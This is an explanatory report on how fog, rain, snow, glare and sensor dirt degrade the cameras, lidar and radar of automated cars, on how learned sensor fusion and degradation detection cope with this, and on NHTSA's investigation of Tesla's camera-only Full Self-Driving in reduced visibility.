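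Very heavy rain can also create extra radar points. In rain of 98 mm per hour, Weihmayr and colleagues recorded more points than expected within 15 metres. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* cites experiments in which rain of 45 mm per hour shortened lidar's recognition distance by about 30 per cent and removed 45 per cent of valid points. Rain this intense is rare in most places, and ordinary rain may cause more trouble by wetting the sensors than by falling in front of them.

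Snowflakes are large enough to return separate laser echoes, which can look like small objects. *WeatherMamba*, a paper on lidar in bad weather, notes that controlled snowfall experiments found weaker echoes, false detections and contaminated sensors. Snow also changes the scene itself, which would be a problem even for a perfect sensor. It covers lane markings and alters the road surface that a car may use to work out its position, according to the systematic review *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*.

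### Darkness and glare

Darkness mainly affects cameras. In low light, a camera must either expose each frame for longer, which blurs anything moving, or amplify a weak signal, which adds noise. Lidar and radar emit their own light or radio waves, so they work about as well at night as by day. In Ritter's comparison of methods for measuring distance, ordinary colour cameras performed well by day but were limited at night.

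Glare gives a camera too much light. A pixel saturates when it receives more light than it can record, and then appears white whatever is there. Stray light inside the lens also spreads over neighbouring pixels. Shortening the exposure restores detail in the bright area but turns the darker parts of the scene black. Ritter shows an example in which pedestrians beside a car's headlight disappear from the image.

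Low sun can affect lidar too, because sunlight contains the near-infrared wavelengths that lidar uses, and the detector registers them as noise. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, a newer type of lidar that sends a continuous beam of changing frequency can reject sunlight, but it remains more expensive. Sun glare does not affect radar.

### Water and dirt on the sensor cover

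Some of the largest losses that Smith and colleagues recorded came from water on the equipment. In light rain (less than 7 mm per hour), droplets on the window in front of the camera sometimes blurred its image more than much heavier rain had earlier that day. During a night of fog, the radar echoes steadily weakened although visibility stayed about the same, which the researchers attribute to water building up on the targets and the sensor. One echo remained weak after the fog had cleared, and after heavy rain all three kinds of sensor took time to recover.

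Fog may weaken radar by leaving water on the sensor's cover. Panwar and colleagues applied no fog degradation to the radar data in FogDrive, so it omits this effect. Rain gauges and visibility readings don't measure the condition of the cover. Mud, frost and road dirt can also block it. Heaters, water-repellent coatings and wipers help, although cleaning can wear the surface over time.

### Which sensors fail together

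A second sensor helps most when it keeps working in conditions where the first fails. Lidar and radar can compensate for a camera in darkness, but in thick fog at night, radar may be the only one of the three that can detect objects far ahead. How well the software handles losing the other two depends on its sensor fusion. Spray from a lorry can coat the whole front of a car, so several sensors may fail at once even when the air is fairly clear.

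| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Sensors affected together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Echoes weaken; backscatter hides objects and adds false points | Little loss in the air; some from wet surfaces | Camera and lidar |
| Heavy rain | Blur and lower contrast | Shorter range, fewer valid points | Weaker echoes, clutter close to the car | All three |
| Snow | Flakes obscure the view; lane markings disappear | False points from flakes | Little loss from light, dry snow | Camera and lidar; all three if snow covers the sensors |
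| Darkness | Noise and motion blur | Little effect | No effect | Camera only |
| Glare | Saturated pixels hide nearby objects | Noise when facing the sun | No effect | Camera, and sometimes lidar |
| Water, dirt or ice on the cover | Blurred or blocked image | Weaker echoes or blocked areas | Weaker echoes, especially through water | All three |

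## How learned sensor fusion works and why it fails when one sensor is degraded

When fog weakens the camera and lidar but leaves the radar working, the software should rely on the radar more than it normally does. The classical rule for combining measurements gives the right amount. It weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its typical error. For two readings x₁ and x₂ with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂:

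fused estimate = (x₁ ÷ σ₁² + x₂ ÷ σ₂²) ÷ (1 ÷ σ₁² + 1 ÷ σ₂²)

fused error = 1 ÷ √(1 ÷ σ₁² + 1 ÷ σ₂²)

No other weighted average has a smaller expected error, as long as both sensors are right on average and their errors are independent.

Suppose the radar puts a cyclist 40 metres ahead and a camera puts her at 60 metres. If the fusion software assumes a typical error of one metre for each sensor, it weights them equally and estimates 50 metres, with a calculated error of 0.7 metres. But if fog has raised the camera's typical error to 10 metres, the radar should get a hundred times the camera's weight, which gives an estimate of 40.2 metres. With equal weights, the typical error is about five metres, seven times the calculated figure. A car gaining nine metres a second on the cyclist would reach her about a second earlier than the 50-metre estimate implies.

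Two readings that are each accurate to a metre should almost never differ by more than about four metres, so a gap of 20 metres means that at least one sensor is much less accurate than assumed, though the gap alone does not show which one.

To use this rule, engineers need to know each sensor's error in the current conditions. Most learned fusion systems never calculate this error and instead use weights set during training.

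### Fusion in a bird's-eye-view grid

*BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a system of the same name that combines cameras and lidar, and many later robustness tests use it. Another group published a similar system under the same name, but the figures below are for Liu and colleagues' version.

A neural network first converts each camera image into a coarse array of features, lists of numbers that describe what is in each part of the image. An image shows the cyclist's direction but not her distance, so for each part of the image the network estimates a probability for each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 metres. It then places a copy of that part's features at each distance, multiplied by that distance's probability. If the cyclist is 40 metres away and the network gives 40 metres a probability of 0.6 and 45 metres a probability of 0.1, a strong copy of her features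 lands at her position and a weaker one lands five metres behind her. Six cameras produce about two million of these copies, and the program adds up the ones that fall within each square of the grid.

Lidar measures distance directly, so the network doesn't have to estimate it. A second network groups the lidar points into small blocks, extracts features from them and flattens the result onto the same grid. Each square now has a list of numbers from the camera and another from the lidar, which the program joins end to end. Convolutional layers then combine each square with its neighbours, so the network can also correct small mismatches between the two sensors. The last layers use the combined grid to predict the centre, size, direction and speed of each object.

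Each output of those convolutions is a sum of camera and lidar values, each multiplied by a weight that training has set to make the predicted boxes match the labelled ones. After training, the weights stay fixed, even in fog. The network can still respond to signs of a degraded sensor, such as a grid with very few lidar points, because later layers depend on the output of earlier ones. But it learns to do so only if the training data contain those signs and responding to them improves the predictions.

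### Fusion by attention

Attention-based systems calculate new weights for every frame. They start with a few hundred object queries, each a list of numbers that stands for one possible object at one position. The network compares a query with the features from both sensors and gives each feature a score, s, for how well it matches. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of feature i = exp(sᵢ) ÷ sum of exp(s) over all features

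If there were only one camera feature, with a score of 0, and one lidar feature, with a score of 2, the lidar feature would get 88 per cent of the weight. The network adds the weighted features to the query, and after several rounds it turns the query into a bounding box.

A blank image can thus lose most of its influence within a single frame. But the score measures how well a feature matches the query, and training alone determines what counts as a match, so false lidar points from fog could still score highly.

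*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents MoME, a system that adds an explicit choice of sensor for each query. MoME has three decoders, which turn queries into boxes. One uses only camera features, one uses only lidar features, and one uses both. A small network called a router chooses a decoder for each query based on the features around the query's position.

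### Reliance on lidar

Most of these tests use nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second drives in Boston and Singapore. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the labelled objects with fewer false alarms. A detection counts only if its centre is within a set distance of the real object's centre, with limits ranging from half a metre to four metres.

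In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) degraded the inputs to a BEVFusion network trained on clean nuScenes data, without retraining it. They blurred the camera images in patches shaped like real dirt on a lens and deleted lidar points at random. The table gives mAP for the fused system and for versions that use only one sensor.

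| Condition | Cameras only | Lidar only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 35.6 | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| Cameras soiled | 20.9 | 64.7 | 65.7 |
| 60% of lidar points deleted | 35.6 | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 90% of lidar points deleted | 35.6 | 34.1 | 50.1 |

The fused system still scored well above either sensor alone with 90% of the lidar points removed. Its score fell far more with damaged lidar than with dirty cameras, which Kumar and colleagues take as a sign that it depends more on lidar. Their lidar test is milder than fog in one respect, because random deletion thins near and far objects equally and adds no false points.

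Losing the lidar completely has a very different effect. Zhang, Wang and Zuo removed all lidar points from their own trained copy of BEVFusion in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), and its score fell from 66.9 to 0.0. The cameras were still working, and a camera-only detector they trained separately scored 32.6 on the same data.

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Yu and colleagues (2022) had already proposed testing whether a fused system that loses one sensor does at least as well as a system built for the other sensor alone. BEVFusion fails this test badly without lidar, and seems to fail it without cameras too. When Park, Kim and colleagues blanked all six camera images, its score fell from 68.5 to 58.8, below the 64.7 in Kumar's table for the lidar-only version.

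Training explains much of this failure. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, lidar alone scored 57.6, cameras alone 33.3 and both together 66.4. Lidar supplies exact distances, so relying on it reduces training error fastest. Because lidar data are always present, training does little to teach the network to locate objects from images alone. An empty lidar grid then gives the fusion layers a combination of inputs that was absent from training. Zhang and colleagues call this reliance "modality dominance" and add that corrupted features from one sensor can suppress good information from the other once the two are mixed.

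### Shared errors and misalignment

A second sensor also helps less when both are wrong for the same reason. If two sensors each have a typical error σ, and their errors have a correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

If two sensors each have a typical error of one metre and their errors are independent, averaging their measurements reduces the error to 0.7 metres. When the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has an error of 0.95 metres, so the second sensor improves accuracy very little. Software that assumes independence will still calculate the error as 0.7 metres.

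Zhang and colleagues ran BEVFusion in simulated weather that degraded the cameras and lidar together. In the densest fog, fusion still helped, scoring 50.0 against 34.7 for a lidar-only detector and 17.1 for a camera-only one. In snow at the fourth of five severity levels, BEVFusion scored 7.0 and the lidar-only detector 11.9. The camera-only detector scored zero there because the images were so poor, and adding them to the lidar data seems to have made detection worse. At the highest level, every detector scored below 3. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also tests models trained only on clean data, degrading both sensors at once with heavy fog, snow and motion blur. It reports that its own design, which adapts how it combines the sensors, beat the systems it was compared with.

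Fusion can also fail when both sensors work correctly, if the software places their readings in different spots. Yu and colleagues describe how vibration and loose mountings turn a camera slightly from its recorded orientation, and they simulate errors of up to five degrees. At 40 metres, an error of one degree shifts an object's apparent position sideways by 0.7 metres, and five degrees shifts it by 3.5 metres, enough to put the camera and lidar readings of one cyclist in different lanes. Delays cause similar errors. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so an image that arrives that late shows the street from 1.4 metres further back. Yu and colleagues report that in rare cases one sensor's data can freeze for over a minute.

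The benchmark *MultiCorrupt* (2024) covers ten kinds of fault, including misalignment in space and time. The five fusion detectors it compares have different weaknesses, depending on the fault and how they combine sensor data. A good score in one kind of bad weather therefore doesn't reliably predict performance in another.

### Too few examples of bad weather

Kumar and colleagues simulated sensor faults because nuScenes has too little severe fog, heavy rain or lens dirt for a controlled test. The shortage also affects training, because a network trained on almost no dense fog has too few examples to learn how to change the weight it gives each sensor in fog.

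The rain in nuScenes seems to be mild. MoME scored 72.2 in the rainy scenes and 71.2 across the whole validation set, and BEVFusion scored 69.9 and 68.5. These results show that learned fusion can cope with ordinary rain, but they are little evidence of how it performs in a downpour.

Night scores are much lower and harder to interpret. BEVFusion scored 42.8 on night scenes. Liu and colleagues found that a lidar-only detector's score also fell, from 62.8 by day to 35.4 at night. Lidar works about as well in the dark, so most of that fall must have another cause, such as a different mix of objects in the night recordings or too few night examples in training. When Zhang and colleagues simulated night by changing only the images, BEVFusion lost less than five points even at the darkest setting. So the real night scores probably overstate how much darkness affects the sensors, while the simulation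 leaves out whatever else makes those scenes hard.

### Training with missing sensors

The simplest remedy is sensor dropout, which randomly removes one sensor's data during training so that the network must work without it. Zhang and colleagues removed the lidar data from a quarter of the training examples and the images from another quarter. They also built Grace-BEV, which extends BEVFusion and similar systems and keeps a camera path that does not depend on lidar. They first trained that path on images alone, then trained the network to combine it with lidar.

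| System | All sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion, ordinary training | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion, sensor dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| MoME | 70.3 | 40.6 | 61.4 |

The mAP figures in all four rows come from Zhang and colleagues. Dropout alone did more harm than good. It lowered BEVFusion's score by almost 11 points with all sensors working, and lowered it even when the cameras were missing. Without lidar, BEVFusion with dropout still scored only 12.1, far below the camera-only detector's 32.6.

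Without lidar, Grace-BEV reached 32.8, just enough to pass Yu's test, and it did slightly better than ordinary BEVFusion with every sensor working. The order of training mattered a great deal, since the same design trained all at once scored only 41.6 with all sensors and 4.8 without lidar. MoME did better than Grace-BEV without lidar, but it is a different network with more than twice as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its router.

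*MambaFusion* (2026), which also used dropout, reports that its model kept 85 per cent of its mAP without cameras and 67 per cent without lidar. Together, these results show that a fused system can keep working after losing a sensor, but is far less accurate when that sensor is the lidar.

Sensor dropout mainly protects against the failures simulated in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained Grace-BEV with missing cameras but never with missing lidar, it scored 5.2 without lidar. Training on complete failures can help somewhat with partial ones. Park, Kim and colleagues trained MoME's router only on complete sensor losses, yet the router sent 62 per cent of queries to the camera decoder when they limited the lidar to a 120-degree view. MoME scored 50.6 in that test, compared with 43.9 for the attention-based system it extends.

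Fog is harder to recognise than a missing sensor. In simulated fog, MoME's router sent 99 per cent of queries to the decoder that uses both sensors, slightly more than in clear conditions. This may have been the right choice, since MoME still scored 67.9 in the fog. Still, the router's success at detecting a dead sensor doesn't show that it will detect a weakened one.

### Training on simulated weather

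Developers can instead add fog, rain or snow to clear recordings and train on the result. This produces as many examples as they want, and the labels remain correct because the objects haven't moved. Yu and colleagues tried this with simulated sensor faults, such as dirty lenses and missing lidar points. Performance improved moderately, but it was still much worse with faults than on clean data.

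The value of this training depends on how realistic the simulation is. The fog in Zhang's tests adds haze to the images, deletes more lidar points at greater distances and weakens the rest. As described, it doesn't add the false points that real fog produces close to the sensor. A network trained on it could learn to cope with missing points but still brake for false ones. A network trained on FogDrive, whose radar readings include no effects of fog, would learn to rely on radar as much in fog as in clear air.

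In simulated weather, Grace-BEV beat the systems it extends in all 25 combinations of weather and severity, by 1 to 7 points, without any training on such weather. That suggests that an independent camera path also helps when a sensor is only partly degraded. In the heaviest snow, however, it raised BEVFusion's score only from 0.5 to 2.5, which is still too low for driving. Researchers would have to test the same network in real fog to find out how much of the simulated gain carries over.

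### Weights that follow estimated reliability

The remaining approach, which comes closest to the classical rule, is to estimate how good each sensor's data are at each moment and weight them accordingly. Grace-BEV does this in a limited way, using a router to set the balance between a camera path guided by lidar and one independent of it. The lidar-guided path gets an average weight of 0.81 with clean data and 0.49 with no lidar. Zhang and colleagues caution that this weight is not a calibrated estimate of the lidar's reliability.

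In *RAF* ("reliability-aware fusion"), Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) estimate reliability separately for each part of the camera image. They added a camera to two existing detectors that combine lidar with 4D radar, a newer type of radar that also measures height. They tested the method on K-Radar, a dataset of real driving in rain, fog, sleet and snow, with about 17,500 frames for training and as many for testing.

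Nobody had labelled which parts of the images were reliable, so the researchers labelled whole recordings as clear, partly blocked or fully blocked. During training, the program compares the lidar and radar features at each point with the camera features at the same place. It trains this comparison to give high similarity in clear images and low similarity in fully blocked ones. The similarity scores then serve as labels for a small network that predicts reliability from the image alone. Reliability R runs from 0 to 1, and the system multiplies the camera features by

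0.2 + 0.8 × R

A completely unreliable patch thus keeps a fifth of its usual strength. The table shows results for L4DR, the stronger of the two detectors. The score is average precision for cars, measured from above. A detection counts if the overlap between the predicted and real boxes is at least half of their combined area.

| Camera image | Lidar and radar | With camera, ordinary fusion | With camera, RAF |
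|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 77.0 | 80.2 | 80.4 |
| Partly blocked | 78.4 | 78.1 | 82.1 |
| Fully blocked | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |

Ordinary fusion made the detector worse when snow, rain or fog blocked the whole image. RAF removed that loss and helped most when part of the image was still usable. With RAF, L4DR's score over the whole test set rose from 77.5 to 82.0, and the other detector, 3D-LRF, improved from 64.5 to 71.0. In heavy snow, L4DR improved from 53.8 to 60.4.

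A network whose design includes reliability weights doesn't necessarily learn sensible ones. When the system learned reliability only from its detection errors, L4DR's overall score fell to 76.4, from 78.6 with ordinary fusion. With the clear and blocked labels, it rose to 80.2. The last 1.8 points came from allowing for small calibration errors by searching a five-by-five window of positions for the best match between sensors, instead of using only the exact position.

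RAF rates only the camera. It treats lidar and radar as the reference, though fog and wet sensor covers can degrade those too, and Park, Jeong and Yoon leave that problem to future work. Engineers can't put RAF's reliability score into the inverse-variance formula, because the score isn't an error in metres. The tests covered one class of vehicle, in a strip about 13 metres wide, and the system processed about four frames a second on a desktop graphics card. Even so, these tests are stronger evidence than the simulated ones, because the weather was real.

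### Cameras alone or several sensors

If bad fusion can make a car's perception worse, a company might do better to use only cameras, as Tesla does. One argument for this is that people drive by sight, and roads, signs and brake lights suit human eyes, so images must contain enough information to drive well.

Human drivers show that sight can be enough for a human brain in conditions where people drive safely, but cameras may not see as well as eyes, and current networks may not understand images as well as people do. On nuScenes, cameras alone score about half as high as lidar at locating objects. People also drive badly when they can't see, so it would be harder for a car with the same limits to drive better than they do in fog.

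Supporters of cameras reasonably reply that a car has cameras on all sides and never drives drunk or tired, so it could be safer than people without seeing any better. The nuScenes networks also learned from only about 28,000 labelled samples, a tiny fraction of what a large fleet can record. And a driver needs more than exact positions. In Liu's tests of mapping lanes, crossings and pavements, cameras scored 56.6 out of 100 and lidar scored 48.6.

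The second argument is that conflicting sensors add noise. Radar can report ghost objects, and software that treats them as real will brake unnecessarily. If radar contributes little in clear weather, these false alarms occur every day, while the benefit is limited to a few foggy days. The RAF experiments confirm that an extra sensor can do harm, although the harmful sensor in those experiments was the camera.

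Removing a sensor ends the disagreement but doesn't correct errors in the sensor that remains. If the camera puts the cyclist at 60 metres when she is at 40, a car without radar will act on the camera's figure, with no second reading to suggest a mistake. The case for dropping radar therefore depends on whether engineers can find good weights for radar readings. RAF suggests that they can for camera readings, at least in part, but it didn't test false radar readings.

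The third argument is that cameras are cheap, so a company can put them in every car it sells and collect far more examples of unusual situations. Using several sensors also requires careful calibration and more computing power; adding a camera and RAF to L4DR cut its speed by about a fifth. More data can teach a network to make better use of a poor image, but it can't restore what the image never recorded, such as a pedestrian behind saturated pixels. No objects are visible in K-Radar's fully blocked images, yet lidar and radar together still scored 59.0.

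The case for using several sensors depends on them failing at different times, which often isn't true in fog or when mud covers the front of the car. It also depends on the software being able to use whichever sensor still works. BEVFusion scored zero without lidar, so having another working sensor doesn't guarantee this, though Grace-BEV and MoME show that training can recover part of the loss.

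Crash records can't settle the dispute over camera-only cars, because Tesla has no crash rate that can be compared with Waymo's, and the two companies also differ in their maps, service areas and software. The sensor tests support using several sensors in a driverless car that has to keep driving at night and in fog, provided its developers test the fused system with each sensor degraded. The case for using only cameras is much stronger in good visibility. A camera-only car could also be safe in fog by slowing down or stopping, but only if it can detect when its cameras' view is no longer good enough.

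## How a system can tell that it no longer sees well enough

A car can still be safe when its sensors see poorly, as long as its software detects the loss and slows the car enough to stop within their reduced range. Suppose fog prevents a car from detecting a pedestrian in dark clothes until she is 20 metres ahead. At 30 km/h, with half a second to react and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car stops in about 10 metres. At 50 km/h it would need 23 metres, so it would hit her at about 22 km/h.

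Degradation detection recognises when the sensors no longer see well enough and triggers a warning or a safe response. It has to work without information about what the sensors have missed. A camera image of an empty road in thick fog can look almost the same as one with a pedestrian hidden in the fog.

### Checking images and comparing sensors

The simplest methods check image quality, for example by measuring contrast, edge sharpness and the share of saturated pixels. Software can also detect dirt on the camera cover, because a smear stays in the same part of the image while the street moves past.

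However, an image of a plain wall or a snowy field can have low contrast even in clear air, because the scene has few edges. Developers can instead train a network on images people have labelled as clear, foggy or dazzled, much as the RAF researchers trained theirs on clear and blocked recordings. Such a network may not recognise a kind of obstruction missing from its training images, such as blowing dust.

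Another method compares sensors with each other. For two sensors with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the software can calculate

disagreement = difference between readings ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

In the earlier cyclist example, the camera and radar distances differ by 20 metres. If we assume an error of one metre for each sensor, the value is about 14. Values above three should be rare while both sensors work normally, so repeated high values are good evidence of a fault. A third sensor or a detailed map can help show which sensor is wrong. For example, if the map shows a large sign 80 metres ahead and the camera doesn't detect it, the camera is probably at fault.

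Comparing sensors doesn't reveal a problem when they are wrong in the same way. In thick fog, a camera and a lidar may both miss a pedestrian and indicate that the road is empty. A car with only cameras can compare the ones with overlapping views, which may reveal one dirty lens, but fog affects all of them.

### Predicted uncertainty and confident mistakes

Developers can also train a network to predict its own error. For each object, the network gives both a distance and a typical error σ, and training tries to minimise

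penalty = error² ÷ (2σ²) + ln σ

If the distance is wrong by 2 metres, a predicted σ of 1 metre gives a penalty of 2.0, and an overcautious σ of 4 metres gives 1.5. The penalty is lowest, at 1.2, when σ is 2 metres. Over many examples, training therefore pushes σ towards the size of the network's errors. But this applies only to situations like those in the training data. If the data contain no dense fog, σ may stay at its clear-weather value while the error grows.

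For a similar reason, networks that classify objects can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. They usually turn scores into probabilities with the formula that attention-based fusion uses for its weights, so scores of 2 for "road" and 0 for "pedestrian" give "road" a probability of 88 per cent. If an unfamiliar image happens to triple the scores, to 6 and 0, the probability rises to 99.8 per cent, although the network has learned nothing about such images to justify the increase. The probabilities must also add up to 100 per cent across the categories that developers chose, which usually don't include one for images too foggy to classify.

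Fog can cause this kind of mistake without producing unusual scores. In clear training images, a patch with no edges is nearly always empty road, sky or wall. A pedestrian whose contrast has fallen to a few per cent looks much the same, so the network classifies the patch as empty with high confidence. Checking the confidence of each detected object doesn't help, because the pedestrian isn't among them.

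Developers can test whether a network's confidence matches its accuracy. If the network is well calibrated, nine in ten of the objects it reports with 90 per cent confidence are real. If it is overconfident on recorded data, developers can correct it, but a correction based on clear days may not work in fog.

An ensemble is a group of networks that do the same job but start training from different random values. Their outputs tend to be similar on familiar inputs, because the training data have pushed all the networks towards the same answer, and to differ on unfamiliar ones. Suppose five networks estimate the distance to a cyclist in clear air as 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 metres. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.6 metres. If their estimates in fog are 31, 37, 44, 58 and 70 metres, the standard deviation is 16 metres, and the software should treat the average as unreliable.

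Five networks need about five times as much computing, unless they share some of their layers. They also tend to have the same gaps in their training data. If all five have learned to classify a featureless patch as empty road, their outputs will agree even when that is wrong.

### Measuring detection range

A car's software can also compare its current detection range with its normal range. It records the distance at which it first detects each object. If it normally detects cars on a straight road at 150 metres, but the last few appeared at 40 to 60, its range has probably fallen. The cause could be fog, dust or a dirty camera, but the software can choose a safe speed without identifying the cause, because that choice depends on the range.

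The method needs something to detect, and an empty road may have no cars, so the software has to use lane markings, kerbs or landmarks on a map. It must also allow for bends, hills and parked vans, which shorten the view in any weather. Lidar can avoid some of these problems by using echoes from the fog itself. Lee estimated detection range this way on a closed track.

How far a system can see depends on the object it is trying to detect. If the software bases its estimate on tail lamps and reflective signs, the car will drive too fast to stop in time for a pedestrian in a dark coat.

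### Missed warnings and false alarms

Most of these methods produce a number, and developers must choose the level that triggers a warning. In the invented example below, a car drives for 100,000 minutes (about 1,700 hours), and visibility is dangerously poor for 100 of those minutes.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous minutes with a warning | 95 | 70 |
| Dangerous minutes missed | 5 | 30 |
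| Good minutes with a false alarm | 999 | 100 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 9% | 41% |

The low threshold catches nearly all the dangerous minutes, but it also gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of good minutes, or about once every 100 minutes of driving. Good minutes are so much more common than dangerous ones that ten out of eleven warnings are false, and drivers may learn to ignore them. The high threshold annoys drivers less but misses six times as many dangerous minutes.

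Developers can reduce false alarms by making the system wait until the signal has lasted several seconds, but this also delays real warnings. Only better detection can reduce both false alarms and late warnings, and developers need enough recordings of bad visibility to measure how good detection is.

Braking in response to a false alarm can also surprise the driver behind. A US regulator separately investigated 695,000 Teslas for unexpected braking. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the regulator closed the investigation in July 2026 because the evidence showed little hazard to drivers.

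### Why a supervising driver needs time

A warning helps a supervising driver only if it leaves time to look up, understand the problem and act. At 100 km/h, a car covers 83 metres in the three seconds this might take. Firm braking adds 64 metres, so the car needs almost 150 metres to stop.

If fog has cut the detection range to 50 metres, a car travelling faster than 90 km/h reaches an obstacle less than two seconds after detecting it. A warning triggered by the obstacle therefore comes too late. The system has to warn the driver about the fog, or slow the car while the driver takes over. Switching off abruptly could make things worse, because an inattentive driver may not realise that the system has stopped steering.

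Drivers may also have no reason to suspect a problem. A driver can block low sun with a visor and see the road fairly well while glare obscures the camera's view. The car may drive as smoothly as usual until the system misses something.

### The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD), a camera-only Level 2 system, gives such warnings in time. It opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility with FSD in use. In one, a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian. The other three involved Model 3 cars, and one report alleged an injury, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* (CarComplaints.com).

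The investigators sent their first questions on 5 November 2024, and in a memo NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla until 31 January 2025 to answer one of them. Most public information about the results comes from two NHTSA documents dated 18 March 2026, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). One closed the preliminary evaluation, and the other opened the next stage.

Tesla introduced its degradation detection system in mid-2021, when it began to remove radar from its cars. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its report of the crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day.

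By March 2026 NHTSA had counted nine crashes, including one fatal crash and one that caused an injury. It then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and widened it from an estimated 2.4 million vehicles to 3.2 million. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but opening one doesn't mean NHTSA has found a defect.

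FSD's degradation detection allegedly fails to recognise reduced visibility and warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. NHTSA learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. So far, NHTSA has concluded only that the data "raise concerns" about the detection system, both in its original form and after the update.

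Like other crash reports for Level 2 systems, these show that the system can fail, but not how often it does. Nine may also be an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying crashes involving FSD, and the investigators believe this could have led to under-reporting.

### The July 2026 questions

On 2 July 2026 the investigators sent Tesla 24 further requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as conditions, such as airborne particles or light sources, that the vehicle cannot clear and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. According to a footnote, wipers may clear ordinary rain, headlights may deal with darkness, and a change of exposure may deal with bright light.

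The definition of poor visibility depends on what the system can do, not on a fixed distance in metres. Glare that a human driver could cope with still counts if it prevents FSD from classifying what is ahead. Ordinary rain may not count, even if it makes driving harder.

Several of the requests cover the problems described above:

- **Timing.** Tesla must give the time from when an obstruction first comes into view to when the system recognises it, and from first detection to the driver's alert. It must also list any conditions that the system cannot recognise.
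- **Range.** NHTSA wants the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.
- **Errors.** For two pieces of software called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", it asks for thresholds, counts of correct and false detections, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. These questions suggest that both are trained classifiers.
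- **False alarms.** Tesla must describe changes since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking, and whether they caused the system to miss more real cases.
- **Alerts.** In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Electrek (2026), a news site that covers electric cars, calls this softening the warning. NHTSA asks for the reasons and any studies of the effect on drivers.

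NHTSA also asks for monthly mileage totals for each driving mode since July 2024, which the crash reports lack, but it does not ask for a breakdown by weather.

NHTSA also wants the emails, test records and technical reports behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had already submitted. The agency says the document appears particularly relevant to changes in the detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, an article from the Romanian news site Playtech.ro, points out that the document's contents are not public and that its title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case. The title therefore doesn't show that Tesla considered removing radar a mistake.

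### Tesla's position

Tesla analyzed the nine crashes and concluded that its updated detection system might have affected three of them if the cars had had it. Affecting a crash doesn't necessarily mean preventing it, and the conclusion implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

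Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the camera degradation that glare causes, according to NHTSA's summary. The name suggests that the network uses raw light measurements from the camera sensor instead of images already processed for people to view, which could preserve detail that the processing discards. It couldn't recover detail from a saturated pixel, and even a complete solution to glare wouldn't solve the problems of fog and dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results and an assessment of whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

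Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, on the wider dispute over camera-only systems. He said that vision had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier.

Tesla says on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. However, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to someone who posted that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In another, Tesla wrote that FSD could drive in "whiteout conditions". Drivers who believe these statements have less reason to take over when visibility gets worse.

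Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight answers, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and false alarms. Much of the material may never become public. In a separate inquiry into the Cybercab, its robotaxi, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its entire response confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. As of December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a defect finding, a recall or the end of the FSD investigation.

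Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes from November in which Tesla claims better speed handling in bad weather. The notes also describe less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles, where a driver has less time to respond to a late warning.

### What a driverless car must do instead

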